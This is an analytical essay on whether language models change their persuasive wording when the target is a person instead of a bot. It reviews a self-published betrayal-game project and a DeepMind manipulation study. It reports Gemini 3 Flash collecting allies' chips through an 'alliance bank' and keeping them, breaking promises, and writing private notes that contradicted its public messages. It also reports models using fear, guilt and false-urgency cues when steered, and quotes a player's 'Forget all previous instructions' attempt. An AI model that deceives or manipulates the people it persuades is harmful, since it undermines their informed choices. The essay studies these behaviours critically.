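# Do language models change how they persuade when they face a person rather than a bot?

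## What it means to adapt persuasion to an audience

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have become capable writers of persuasive messages. Researchers ask them to win support for a policy, recommend an investment or steer another player in a game. The persuader is the party that tries to change what another party, the target, believes or chooses. The target may be a person, but in many experiments it is a simple program or a second language model. It is an open question whether the persuader writes to all of them in the same way.

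Two invented messages, both asking a commuter to buy an annual rail ticket, illustrate what "the same way" means.

> Regular travellers do better with the annual ticket. It costs £600, against £720 for twelve monthly tickets, a saving of £120 a year.

> You pay £720 a year for monthly tickets when the annual one costs £600. Stop losing £120 a year and buy yours today.

The prices and the purchase are the same, but the persuasive register differs. This register is the manner of a persuasive message, as distinct from its factual content. It consists of whom the message addresses, how urgent it is and how it frames the choice.

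Second-person address is wording aimed directly at the reader, such as "you", "your" and commands like "buy yours". The impersonal message has none, so readers must work out whether "regular travellers" includes them. An urgency cue is wording that presses for a quick decision. "Today" is one, although nothing about the ticket will be different tomorrow. A real closing date would also press the reader, but buyers need to know it, so urgency alone is not a sign of manipulation. Framing is the choice of what to stress about the same option. One message presents the £120 as a gain and the other presents it as a loss. A writer can also choose between evidence and emotion, or between private and common benefit.

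These features can change independently. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) used a language model to label persuasive techniques, from a ready-made list of 40, in 7,657 replies that five language models gave in computer-generated conversations about everyday questions. Framing appeared in 34.3% of the replies. Time pressure was rare or absent, though it did occur in human comments on the same questions. The list's "framing" may not match the definition above exactly, and the labels did not cover pronouns. Still, framing was so much more common than time pressure that a change in framing is not enough to infer a change in urgency, and a model's success at persuading is not enough to infer a change in either.

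### Persuasion and manipulation

Definitions of persuasion usually assume a human persuader with intentions. Jones and Bergen's review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), later published in a journal as *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), offers definitions for use with language models. Their broadest term, influence, covers any change that one party causes in another's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that appeals to the target's thinking or decision-making and that the target could in principle resist, which rules out coercion. It can be rational persuasion, which works openly through reason, evidence and sound argument, or manipulation, which works covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how the target makes decisions. They define deception as manipulation that works through false beliefs.

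The target in these definitions is an "agent" rather than a person, so they can include a program that makes decisions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey whose current version covers work up to October 2025, has a narrower scope. It includes only intentional attempts to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour, and it requires a measured human outcome, which excludes papers that examine linguistic features of the text without recording how a recipient responded. That rule is sensible for a survey of effectiveness, but it would exclude a study that only counted "you" and "now", even though such a study could be relevant to the question of register.

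The second ticket message is not obviously manipulative on Jones and Bergen's definition, because the reader can see both prices and do the subtraction. It would become manipulative if the writer added a deadline that did not exist. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, draws the same distinction. One of its eight manipulative cues (features of a message that a rater counts as signs of manipulation) is a *false* sense of urgency or scarcity. The list also includes appeals to guilt and to fear, but not plain direct address. A count of manipulative cues therefore overlaps with a description of register but cannot replace it. The line between honest and manipulative persuasion is also not always sharp. Jones and Bergen suggest there may be no clear line when facts are used selectively, as they are in much framing.

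### Four kinds of target

A scripted bot decides and replies by fixed rules. It might accept any proposal that scores above a set value on the criteria it was given. The words "you" and "today" have no effect on it unless its programmer wrote a rule for them. In *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind*, Moore, Overmark and colleagues (2026) use such a bot to study whether a model takes account of what its target knows and wants when persuading it.

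The target can also be another language model that takes part as itself. It writes fluent prose, often in much the same style as the persuader, and its answers depend on the wording of the messages it receives. A simulated user differs only in that the experimenter has told the model to play a human conversation partner. Poungpeth and colleagues built 6,000 conversations with simulated users. They took the opening questions from Reddit posts and gave each simulated user one of 15 response styles, including argumentative replies, requests for advice and emotional venting.

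In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. The model held a stance for feminism in one version of the experiment, held one against it in another, and had no stance to defend in a third. The analysis separates the content of the model's arguments from the way it managed the conversation. This is close to the distinction between factual content and register, but managing a conversation also includes things like agreeing with the speaker to please them. The version without a stance also shifted opinions, towards feminism, so a shift in opinion is poor evidence of how, or even whether, a model was trying to persuade.

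Researchers have good reasons to use simulated users, the most obvious being cost. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 participants through crowd-working platforms in three countries for nine studies. Simulated users don't have to be recruited or paid, and the experimenter can run them again the next day with a new model.

Artificial targets also give the experimenter control. A scripted bot with no randomness answers the same move the same way every time, so variation in the conversation must start with the persuader. Simulated users are less predictable, but the experimenter can still assign their behaviour. Poungpeth and colleagues prompted the two sides separately, one turn at a time, so that an instruction to the "user" to be argumentative could not reach the other model's prompt.

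The ethical reason for using scripted bots matters most in studies of manipulation, because nobody can justify doing people real harm to find out how a model would do it. To protect their participants, Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds, food supplements and campaign groups in their experiments and explained the deception afterwards. Scripted bots don't need these protections because they have no savings to lose.

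All three substitutes are weak on ecological validity, the degree to which a test resembles the situation it stands in for. Akbulut and colleagues raise this objection to simulated users in particular. They found manipulative cues at a higher rate in their generated dialogues than in conversations with real participants, and think this is likely because real and synthetic participants behave differently.

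Researchers already use simulated users to estimate the risks that a model poses to people. These tests will underestimate the risks if the model writes more insistently to people than to bots, and overestimate them if it does the opposite.

### Where a difference in wording can come from

Suppose a model sends the impersonal ticket message to a scripted bot and the direct one to a person. The model may have a manner it uses only with humans, but other differences between the two conversations could also explain the change.

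A model may adapt its persuasion to its partner's stated identity, which is what the experimenter tells it about who or what it is dealing with. The prompt (the instructions that the model receives before it writes) may describe the partner as a volunteer, as an automated program or not at all. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) draws on Bell's 1984 theory of audience design, which holds that speakers fit their style to whoever they think is listening, and not only to the topic. Bell distinguished the addressee from auditors, who are known listeners but are not being addressed, and from overhearers, a distinction that is useful for interpreting experiments on models. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo told groups of debating models that human researchers, an automated auditing system or nobody was monitoring them, and kept the debate topic the same. This changed the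 stated identity of the observer, but not the models' debating partners.

A partner's behaviour can affect how a model persuades, regardless of what the model has been told about the partner. People object, change the subject and ask what the catch is. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026), an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, describes a study of 244 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged an analysis that a model had produced, the model argued harder for it instead of reconsidering, adding appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. A bot whose rules contain no objections would not have triggered this response. Someone who compared the model's messages to such a bot with its messages to the consultants might well conclude that it presses harder because they are human, when it was reacting to their objections. Partner behaviour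 can also have a subtler effect through accommodation, in which a writer's style moves towards or away from the other party's.

The task and the prompt can also differ between human and bot partners. A game against a bot may call for one short message in a fixed format, while a person gets an open chat window, where a model is more likely to write "you" whoever the partner is. The topic can differ too. In the conversations that Poungpeth and colleagues generated, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of the models' turns on mental health, against 19.6% across all topics. The mix of techniques changed much less between the 15 styles of simulated user than between topics, although emotional venting did draw more encouragement and affirmation. An experiment that gave its human participants one topic and its bots another could therefore find a large difference in register even if the models did not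 adapt to their audience.

When an experimenter replaces a bot with a person, several things usually change at once. The prompt mentions a participant, the replies are shorter and less tidy, and the format is looser. At most part of the resulting difference in the model's wording is adaptation to a believed audience, meaning a change that follows from the partner's stated identity or from what the model infers about its partner.

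Adaptation to an audience is harder to identify when the persuader has to infer whether its partner is a person or a bot. If the prompt doesn't specify this and the reply to the ticket message is "sorry on my phone, whats the catch", a persuader could take the missing punctuation as a sign of a human and write differently for that reason. It could also simply answer a casual question casually, as it would if a bot had written the same words. Both processes may produce the same text, so the text alone may not show whether the persuader made the inference. Jones and Bergen note that models are sensitive enough to context to tailor messages to a user's writing style, demographic information or subtler cues. This makes the inference plausible but doesn't show that it happens.

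Jones and Bergen describe an unresolved dispute over whether language models have beliefs. One way around it is to define terms like "belief" through a system's behaviour or training. By such a definition, a persuader has a belief about its audience to the extent that it holds information about who the partner is and changing only that information would change what it writes. This does not attribute experience or a plan to the model. Experimenters can apply the definition by varying who the partner is said to be independently of how the partner behaves, so that some persuaders are told they face a person but receive a bot's replies, while others are told they face a bot but receive a person's.

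## A betrayal game played against other models and then against the public

In January and February 2026 an independent project had language models play a game of alliances and betrayal, first against one another and then against members of the public. The project counted certain phrases in both phases, so the same models can be compared across the two audiences. But more than the audience changed between the phases, and the project's headline comparison sets a count for one model beside a count for several.

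### The rules of So Long Sucker

The game theorists Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik developed So Long Sucker in 1950. The paper *So Long Sucker* (De Carufel and Jerade, 2024) sets out the game's rules for a mathematical analysis. Each of the four players starts with the same number of chips in their own colour, seven in Nash's version and five or six in another. On each turn, a player puts a chip on an empty pile or on top of an existing one, then names the next player, whose colour must not be in that pile. If the pile contains all four colours, the turn passes automatically to the player whose highest chip is furthest down.

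A player captures a pile when two chips of their colour end up directly on top of each other, even if somebody else placed the second one. They must discard at least one of the captured chips, may keep the rest, and play next. Chips in other colours are prisoners, which their holder can play, throw away or give to someone else. A player who has no chips when their turn comes drops out unless another player donates one. The last player left wins, even with no chips in hand.

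No player can be sure of capturing a pile without help. De Carufel and Jerade give an example in which Red could capture a pile if Red had the next turn, but it is Yellow's turn and Yellow is short of chips. Red proposes that Yellow play a blue chip on an empty pile, which would let Yellow name Red as the next player. In return, Red promises to capture the pile and give Yellow the yellow chip inside it. Both gain from the deal, but Yellow has to go first and the rules don't require Red to keep the promise. Players must make such deals in front of the whole table.

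Only one player can win, so every alliance has to end. The rules reward betrayal, but they don't require players to lie. One reader of *So Long Sucker* (2026), the project author's summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that a player could openly state how likely they were to betray a partner and still strike good bargains.

### Two phases and their win rates

The web article *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (January 2026) reports the project's results, and a February article with the same main title adds the games with people. On 10 and 11 January, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B played one another with three, five or seven chips each. The three-chip games lasted about 17 turns and the seven-chip games about 55. The project also ran 16 mirror games, in which four copies of Gemini 3 Flash played each other.

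From 19 January to 19 February, anyone could play against three models on the project's website. People started 6,047 sessions and completed 605 games. This phase added two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, to the original four. Throughout, the models had a "think" tool for writing notes that the other players did not see.

The project is self-published. A copy of the January article on another site describes the research as "conducted independently". In *Which AI Lies Best?*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, the user lout332 answered questions as the project's author and said that there was no academic paper yet. The user also said that language models had helped with the website's text and that a human had reviewed the phrase analysis. The code and the logs of the games between models are public, so others can repeat the counts.

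The January article gives a total of 162 games, while *Deception Scales* (2026), a summary page on the project's website that carries the name of the AI safety organisation Apart Research, gives 146. The smaller total may leave out the mirror games, since there were 16 of them. The published win rates support this explanation. The smallest numbers of games that fit those rates are 43 with three chips, 20 with five and 10 with seven in each of two modes, silent and chat, which add up to 146. Other totals are harder to reconcile. Both pages give 4,768 messages, although players sent messages in the mirror games too. The February article gives 698 games in all, 605 of them with a person, which leaves only 93 for the first phase.

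Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of the seven-chip games against other models and 3.7% of its games against people. The people won 88.4% of the games they completed. The February article concludes that AI deception works on AI but does not yet work on humans. But in *Deception Scales* the 70% comes from the silent games, in which Gemini could not use chat to persuade anyone. It won 90% of the seven-chip games with chat. The 70% and 90% rates each seem to come from only ten games.

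Gemini's 3.7% win rate against people was about average for the three models, which shared the 11.6% of games that people did not win, or just under 4% each. The paper also checks whether people quit when they were losing, and finds that the person had already been eliminated in only 20 of 2,900 unfinished games. But in 98.1% of the unfinished games nobody had been eliminated yet, so this check can't show who was ahead.

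People may have won without having to resist any persuasion. One player on Hacker News beat three models after talking to them only to ask about the rules, and another saw the models announce captures and then fail to make them. A model that plays this badly will lose whatever it writes. A later page from the project, *SLS-Bench v1*, labels its scores "Exploratory" and describes a planned second version in which every model meets the same three opponents and silent games have separate scores. Those changes would make the models comparable with each other but would not add a comparison with people.

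### Banks and rotations

Against the other three models, Gemini 3 Flash routinely offered to hold an ally's chips "for safekeeping", called the arrangement "our alliance bank" and promised to return the chips once the board was clear. Later it declared the bank closed and kept the chips. This is framing, because it makes giving chips to a rival look like making a deposit. The articles claim that Gemini "never technically lied", which seems too charitable given that it promised to return the chips.

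The January article counts 23 mentions of "alliance bank" in games against other models and none in the mirror games. "Rotation", Gemini's word for taking turns fairly, appeared 12 times in games against other models and 377 times in the mirror games. In 607 games with people (the February article uses both 605 and 607), "alliance bank" appeared 7 times. There is no published count of "rotation" for those games.

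The change in "rotation" is the best supported of these results. The word came up 377 times in 16 mirror games, or about six times per player per game, compared with 12 times in the 73 other games that seem to have had chat, or about once every six games. Mirror games have four Gemini players instead of one, which would account for only part of the difference.

Its cause is less clear. The authors believe that Gemini cooperates when it expects others to do the same and exploits them when it detects weakness, which would mean that it adapts to its audience. But when a copy of Gemini proposes a rotation, the three other copies are disposed to write the same kind of thing, and each acceptance gives the others a reason to use the word again. This could account for most of the 377 mentions without any player having judged who its opponents were. The authors also point to the even win rates in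 the mirror games, about 25% for each copy, but four identical players would average that however badly they treated each other.

The evidence on the bank is weaker. One scheme produces several mentions, so a few games could account for all 23, and neither article gives the number of games. *Deception Scales* also lists 23 as the number of Gemini's "alliance proposals" and has no entry for "alliance bank". The two counts may match by chance, or one of the pages may have the wrong label.

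The paper gives no overall count of second-person address or urgency cues, but it quotes Gemini addressing a rival directly in both settings. In a game against other models, Gemini wrote, "Yellow, your constant spamming about captures that didn't happen is embarrassing." In a mirror game, it wrote, "Blue you're up next to keep our perfect rotation going." The first message is contemptuous and the second is friendly. Two quotations can't establish how often Gemini addressed rivals directly.

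### Why 237 and 1,245 are not comparable

The February article reports 237 "gaslighting phrases" in the games between models and 1,245 in the games with people. To gaslight someone is to make them doubt what they have correctly perceived. Compared directly, the counts suggest that the models did this about five times as much when people were playing.

The figure of 237 covers only Gemini 3 Flash. The January article lists four of the model's phrases, "look at the board" (89 uses), "obviously" (67), "as promised" (45) and "you're hallucinating" (36), which add up to 237. *Deception Scales* also gives 237 for Gemini, with another 45 for GPT-OSS, 12 for Kimi and 8 for Qwen. The total for the four models is 302.

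The count of 1,245 covers every model in the public games and uses a different list of phrases. "As promised" accounts for 1,000, "look at the board" for 205, "you're confused" for 14 and "alliance bank" for 7, and the remaining 19 aren't matched to a phrase. "Obviously" and "you're hallucinating" are no longer on the list, although they made up 103 of the original 237. The February figures also don't quite fit together. If Gemini wrote 544 of the phrases, at least 299 of them must have been "as promised", but the article names Kimi and GPT-OSS as the top users of that phrase and credits GPT-OSS with only 228.

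There were also about four times as many games with people. The totals come to 1.6 phrases per game between models and 2.1 per game with people, so the number of games accounts for most of the fivefold difference, even before any correction for models or phrases.

Three phrases have a count in both phases. The rates below use 146 games between models and 607 with people.

| Phrase | Between models: uses by Gemini 3 Flash | Per 100 games | With people: uses by all models | Per 100 games |
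|---|---|---|---|---|
| "look at the board" | 89 | 61 | 205 | 34 |
| "as promised" | 45 | 31 | 1,000 | 165 |
| "alliance bank" | 23 | 16 | 7 | 1 |

One phrase became more common and two became rarer, so the table shows no general rise in manipulative wording. However, it compares one model's rates in January with several models' rates in games with people, which matters most for "as promised". The other three models together wrote 65 of the listed phrases in January. If the authors used the same list for all four models, the January total for "as promised" was at most 110. Over the 73 games with chat, that would be 151 per 100 games, close to the 165 in games with people. The true January figure may well be much lower, but the published numbers don't rule out that the models used the phrase about equally often in both phases.

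The phrase "Look at the board" is a command, so it offers a small sample of second-person address. In the public games it came mainly from Gemini 3 Flash, which played in only 256 of the 566 games that the February article breaks down by team. If Gemini wrote all 205 instances in those games, it used the phrase 80 times per 100 games. Its January rate was 61 per 100 games with the silent games included and 122 without them. Whether Gemini used the phrase more or less often with a person at the table therefore depends on whether the silent games are counted.

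These phrases are not always manipulative, either. "As promised" can follow a promise that the speaker kept, and "you're hallucinating" can be true. A reader of the LessWrong post found that Kimi K2 kept making mistakes about who had which chips, and the author agreed that Kimi struggled to keep track of the game. Gemini mocked Yellow for claiming captures that hadn't happened, but Yellow may simply have been wrong. The February article reports that models wrote "as promised" before breaking a promise or just after betraying an ally, but doesn't give the number of such cases.

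### Why the alliance bank nearly disappeared

The fall in "alliance bank" is too large for the choice of games to explain. Even if only the 256 public games known to include Gemini 3 Flash are counted, the rate is about 3 per 100, compared with 16 in January. The article does not settle on a cause at first. It suggests that the models might have changed their strategy, or that "they get eliminated before they can set it up". Later, it states without qualification that Gemini "already adjusts its behavior based on its opponent".

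Early elimination could plausibly explain some of the fall in Gemini's mentions. A model was the first player to drop out in 96.4% of the games with people, compared with the 75% expected by chance. To run the bank, Gemini has to win an ally's trust, collect the chips and survive long enough to keep them. Counting mentions only over the turns when Gemini was still playing, as a rate per turn, would show how much of the fall comes from its early exits.

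The length of the games may matter too. For examples of the bank, lout332 directed readers to a file of seven-chip games. The February article doesn't give the number of chips in the public games, and the scheme would have had less time to work in shorter ones. A player also reported that the game on the website got stuck after prompting for a donation of chips. Until lout332 fixed this, a scheme that depended on players handing over chips would have been hard to carry out.

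Each game with a person in it also had three models, and all four players could read every message. In Bell's theory of audience design, the person might be the addressee of one message and an auditor of the next. The February article treats its 1,245 phrases as gaslighting of humans, but the count covers everything the models wrote in those games, including their messages to each other. When a model captured a pile, it hit another model 86% of the time, although only two of its three opponents were models. If their messages followed the same pattern, the models addressed only a small part of the counted wording to people.

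The people also wrote differently from the models, and only 507 of them used the chat, so in about 100 games the models had no human messages to react to. In 12 games the person tried to take control of the models with messages such as "Forget all previous instructions", and none of the models complied. The project's results don't include separate phrase counts for games with talkative, hostile and silent people. Those counts would have shown whether the models' wording depended on what their human opponent wrote.

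### The private notes

The think tool could in principle show whether a model planned its messages around a particular opponent. The games between models produced 107 cases in which a private note contradicted a public message. In one, Gemini wrote privately that Yellow was weak and that it should ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow, then betray Blue. Publicly, it invited Yellow to work together.

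The breakdown of the 107 cases contains an error. *Deception Scales* assigns 41 to Gemini, 38 to Kimi, 19 to Qwen and 9 to GPT-OSS, but also records that GPT-OSS never used the think tool, so it had no private notes to contradict. On Hacker News, lout332 attributed all 107 to Gemini. There is no matching count for the public games, so we can't tell from the notes whether the models' private plans and public messages diverged more with people than with other models. The test itself may also influence what models write in such notes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues set out to examine this possibility in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (2026).

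In the public games the models wrote 23,555 private notes, 21,040 of them by Kimi K2. The authors report that 91.8% of the notes mention the human player by colour and take this as a sign that the models were modelling the person's strategy. But each game has only four players, so a note about the state of the game will often name most of them. In the only note the article quotes from these games, Kimi treats an alliance offer from "Blue" as a normal opening move and gives no indication that Blue is a person.

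De Carufel and Jerade write that what players know about each other affects how people play such games. Neither article specifies what the models knew about their opponents. A commenter on Hacker News asked whether the project had hidden the models' names from one another and got no answer, and the February article doesn't mention whether the prompts identified one player as human. If they didn't, the models in the public games knew the person only as another colour, and could have inferred that the player was human only from its moves and messages.

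## Manipulative wording with recruited people and with simulated ones

In the betrayal games, the models and the list of counted phrases also changed when members of the public joined. The Google DeepMind study of manipulation, published in March 2026, allows a closer comparison because Akbulut and colleagues used one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and one list of manipulative cues with both recruited people and simulated participants. Gemini used the cues more than twice as often with the simulated participants.

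In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, King (2026) describes the study as a simulation of misuse, in which the researchers prompted a model to manipulate people on high-stakes topics. The researchers did not design it around comparing recruited people with simulated ones. The simulated dialogues were a supplement, and the paper gives them only a few paragraphs.

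### What the researchers asked the model to do

Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in each country. In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health task they chose between two supplements. In the policy task, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. They then discussed the proposal with Gemini for at least five exchanges and rated their support again.

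About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model. The rest talked to Gemini, which had been given a covert goal, such as winning support for facial recognition. Under explicit steering, the researchers also instructed it to use specific manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, they left that instruction out and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The non-explicit condition therefore doesn't show how often Gemini manipulates people without such instructions, since the prompt still gave it a side to argue and discouraged some of the cues.

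In the simulated dialogues, the participant was instructed to have high or low expertise and high or low resistance, which makes four personas. The low-resistance personas tended to accept Gemini's suggestions, while the high-resistance ones tended to challenge them. All four were told to ask questions where appropriate. The researchers again steered Gemini either explicitly or non-explicitly, and they added a control condition in which it had no side to argue and simply helped the participant decide.

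The paper describes Gemini's goal and tactics in the conditions, but not whether the researchers told it that its partner was a person or a model. The study therefore can't separate the effect of what Gemini was told about its partner from that of the partner's behaviour.

### How a model judge counted the cues

The researchers looked for eight cues: false urgency, fear, guilt, false promises, pressure to conform, "othering and maligning" (attributing bad traits to an outside group or blaming it unfairly), doubt about the people and institutions around the target, and doubt about the target's own perception. A second language model, given a few labelled examples, judged which cues each response contained.

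The main measure is the share of responses with at least one cue, so a response with four cues counts the same as a response with one. The measure does not correct for length. If Gemini wrote longer replies to simulated participants, the rate could have risen without any change in how it phrased each sentence.

To check the judge, the researchers collected 499 model responses from 271 conversations, some simulated and some from early versions of the human studies. The judge found about 94% of the cues in clear examples that two to five outside professors had labelled, and about 93% of the cues it marked were correct.

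The judge did much worse on a harder set of responses that an earlier version of it had flagged, with up to 100 for each cue. Two people labelled each response from written definitions. The judge's accuracy fell to 57%, and the human labels contradicted about 30% of the cues it marked. Experts then labelled a small sample from this set. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with the lay labellers was slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has captured a more stable and conservative idea of the cues. An alpha of 0.15 is weak support for that, and the result mainly suggests that people disagree on the borderline cases.

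The judge rated only the policy conversations, because the researchers had validated it only for that domain. There are no comparable rates for finance or health.

### Twice the rate with simulated participants

The table gives the percentage of Gemini's responses that contained at least one manipulative cue.

| Condition | Recruited people | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | 64.5% |
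| Non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| No side to argue | not tested | 1.9% |

The rate of manipulative wording was 2.1 times as high with simulated participants as with recruited people under explicit steering, and 2.5 times as high under non-explicit steering. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, because about 2,400 people each discussed policy with Gemini for at least five exchanges, producing roughly 12,000 responses or more.

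False alarms by the judge probably can't explain the gap either. Even if 30% of the flagged responses to simulated participants were false alarms, as in the harder test, and none of those to people were, the rates under explicit steering would still be about 45% with simulated participants and 30% with people. The low rate in the control condition also suggests that the judge doesn't flag a response merely because Gemini is talking to another model. But the judge has more chances to make mistakes on persuasive text, and the paper doesn't report its accuracy separately for simulated and human conversations.

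The prompts may also have differed, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. Akbulut and colleagues mention, as an advantage of simulated dialogues, that Gemini could be prompted to act more adversarially than would be acceptable with people. They don't say whether they used harsher prompts for the dialogues behind these rates. They do say the dialogues reproduced the same two conditions, and they attribute the higher rates to differences in how real and simulated participants interact. That would be an odd explanation if they had knowingly changed Gemini's instructions. The prompts were probably the same or nearly the same, but the comparison depends on that.

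The most common manipulative cues with both recruited and simulated participants were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering and maligning. These cues are closest to framing. An appeal to fear about facial recognition, for example, stresses what criminals will do without it, while othering blames a particular group for the problem. The count includes only manipulative versions, so it would exclude a fair description of the risk of crime.

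Only one of the eight cues, false urgency or scarcity, measures urgency directly, and it is not among the three most common. The higher overall rate is therefore poor evidence that Gemini pressed simulated participants to decide faster. No one counted second-person address either. Appeals to guilt often use "you", but they don't have to, as in "people who oppose this are abandoning victims".

Even a large difference in Gemini's wording would not have shown up in how well it persuaded people. Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues in the policy conversations, but did not significantly change whether people strengthened or reversed their view, signed a petition or donated part of their bonus.

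### How simulated users differ from people

If the participants' behaviour caused the gap, simulated participants must have behaved differently from people in ways that matter to a persuader. Akbulut and colleagues don't report how the two groups wrote, but other researchers have compared simulated users with people.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used τ-Bench, a customer service test in which an agent helps a customer with tasks such as exchanging a keyboard. People in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer in 18 of these tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer in the same 18. The agent was always GPT-4o.

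The conversations were similar in length, but the simulated customers asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people. The simulated customers also used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people. These differences were larger than those between groups of people. The human group that asked the most questions did so in 14.5% of its turns, and the most polite group used polite expressions in 24%.

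The agent was also polite more often with simulated customers (52.0% of its turns) than with people (41.1%), although the same model was working on the same tasks. This is indirect evidence about persuasion, because the agent was helping retail customers and politeness doesn't measure pressure.

Disagreement matters more to a persuader. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations with ChatGPT models from WildChat, a public collection, and found points where the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a claim the user had made. Several language models then read the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A judge model labelled a message as pushback if the user doubted or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position.

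| Author of the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The figures for the Claude models come from about 200 conversations, and those for the two GPT models from about 1,800. The rates cover only users who replied, and real users were more likely than the simulators to leave.

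Real users pushed back more than twice as often when the assistant disagreed with them as when it didn't. Luna, the main simulator in the study, pushed back equally often in both cases. Luna responded more to whether the assistant was right. It pushed back on 16.2% of the endorsements that a judge model considered correct and 58.1% of those the judge considered incorrect. For real users, the figures were 7.2% and 12.2%. In one conversation about black holes, the assistant endorsed the user's mistaken argument. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, which was supposed to be playing that user, corrected it.

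The result for Luna depends partly on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request, compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. In a sample of 40 such messages, about half were another way of insisting. If all such claims count as pushback, Luna responds to challenges about as strongly as real users do, though it still pushes back far more often overall. Models did all the labelling, and one alternative judge found almost no difference between Luna and real users in their response to challenges. The variation between simulators is more worrying for anyone who wants to use one, because after a challenge Sonnet pushed back more than twice as often as people did, while Haiku pushed back less often than people.

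Simulated targets can also give in too easily. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 tried to persuade people, who reported their belief after every message. About half hardly changed their belief, while the others tended to shift early and then move part of the way back. A language model with an ordinary prompt did not reproduce these patterns and was too responsive to a naive persuader. A judge model rated its conversations 64.7 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for the real ones. Moore and colleagues' own simulator, which kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated them after each message, scored 81.3.

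*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports results more favourable to simulation. Five people described themselves and then debated a persuader model. Simulated users based on their descriptions debated the same persuader on the same topics, and a judge model scored the persuader on nine-point scales. The persuader averaged 4.94 for persuasive effect with the people and 4.77 with the simulated users. Its scores for conversation quality and personalisation were also close.

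This small test of 50 conversations measured how well the persuader did, not whether it used fear, guilt or urgency. The DeepMind results show that success can be similar even when manipulative wording differs greatly. But Han and colleagues matched each simulated user to a particular person, while the DeepMind personas had fixed levels of resistance. A closer match could plausibly make the persuader's wording more similar with real and simulated users too.

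### How a partner's behaviour changes the amount of pressure

Suppose Gemini is arguing for live facial recognition under explicit steering. A simulated participant with a high-resistance persona replies that the technology leads to wrongful arrests. Gemini hasn't yet persuaded the participant, has an objection to answer and has been instructed to use manipulative cues, so it warns of attackers walking unnoticed through railway stations. The participant objects again because its prompt requires it to, and Gemini's next reply adds an appeal to guilt about the victims.

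A recruited person might make the same first objection and then write "ok, fair point" because they half agree or want to finish the task. Gemini can then move on to a milder argument. It responds to objections the same way in both conversations, but the simulated person raises more of them.

Some simple arithmetic shows how large this effect can be. Let *q* be the share of the partner's messages that contain an objection, *b* the chance that the persuader uses a cue in reply to an objection, and *a* the chance that it uses one in reply to anything else. The overall cue rate is then

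> *qb* + (1 − *q*)*a*

Suppose a persuader uses a cue in half of its replies to objections and in a tenth of its other replies. If people object in 20% of their messages, it uses the cue in 18% of its replies. With a simulated user who objects in 60% of messages, it uses the cue in 34% of its replies, nearly twice as often.

The same formula limits how much objections alone can explain. Under explicit steering, Gemini's cue rate was 34 percentage points higher with simulated participants. If *a* and *b* were the same for both groups, the simulated participants must have objected at least 34 points more often. A difference of exactly 34 points would be enough only if Gemini used a cue in reply to every objection and never otherwise. A gap this large is possible, since two of the four personas have instructions to resist, but other differences in the participants' messages, or in Gemini's prompts,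 probably contributed.

Questions are one possible explanation. A simulated user who asks what will happen if the policy fails invites an answer about dangers, which can easily become an appeal to fear. Staying on topic may also matter. Real users in Huang's data changed the subject in 6–10% of their replies, while the simulators never did, although their prompt may have discouraged it. When a person changes the subject, the persuader has nothing to argue about for some turns, which lowers its cue rate.

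Other differences would reduce the pressure. A low-resistance persona that accepts the first good argument gives the persuader no reason to try fear or guilt. A polite partner may get a politer reply, as the retail conversations suggest. A simulated user that checks facts as Luna does would often dispute an invented deadline. The persuader might then either drop the deadline and turn to evidence, or defend it and press harder. Because this depends on the persuader, the simulated user's behavior alone isn't enough to predict whether the pressure will rise or fall.

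In the DeepMind study's conversations with people, appeals to fear and guilt went with less change in belief and behaviour, which fits this account. The appeals may have put people off, but people who were not going to change their minds may also have kept objecting and drawn more of these appeals from Gemini. The researchers report correlations for whole conversations, which can't distinguish the two explanations. The order of events within each conversation could help, since objections should come before the appeals if resistance prompts them.

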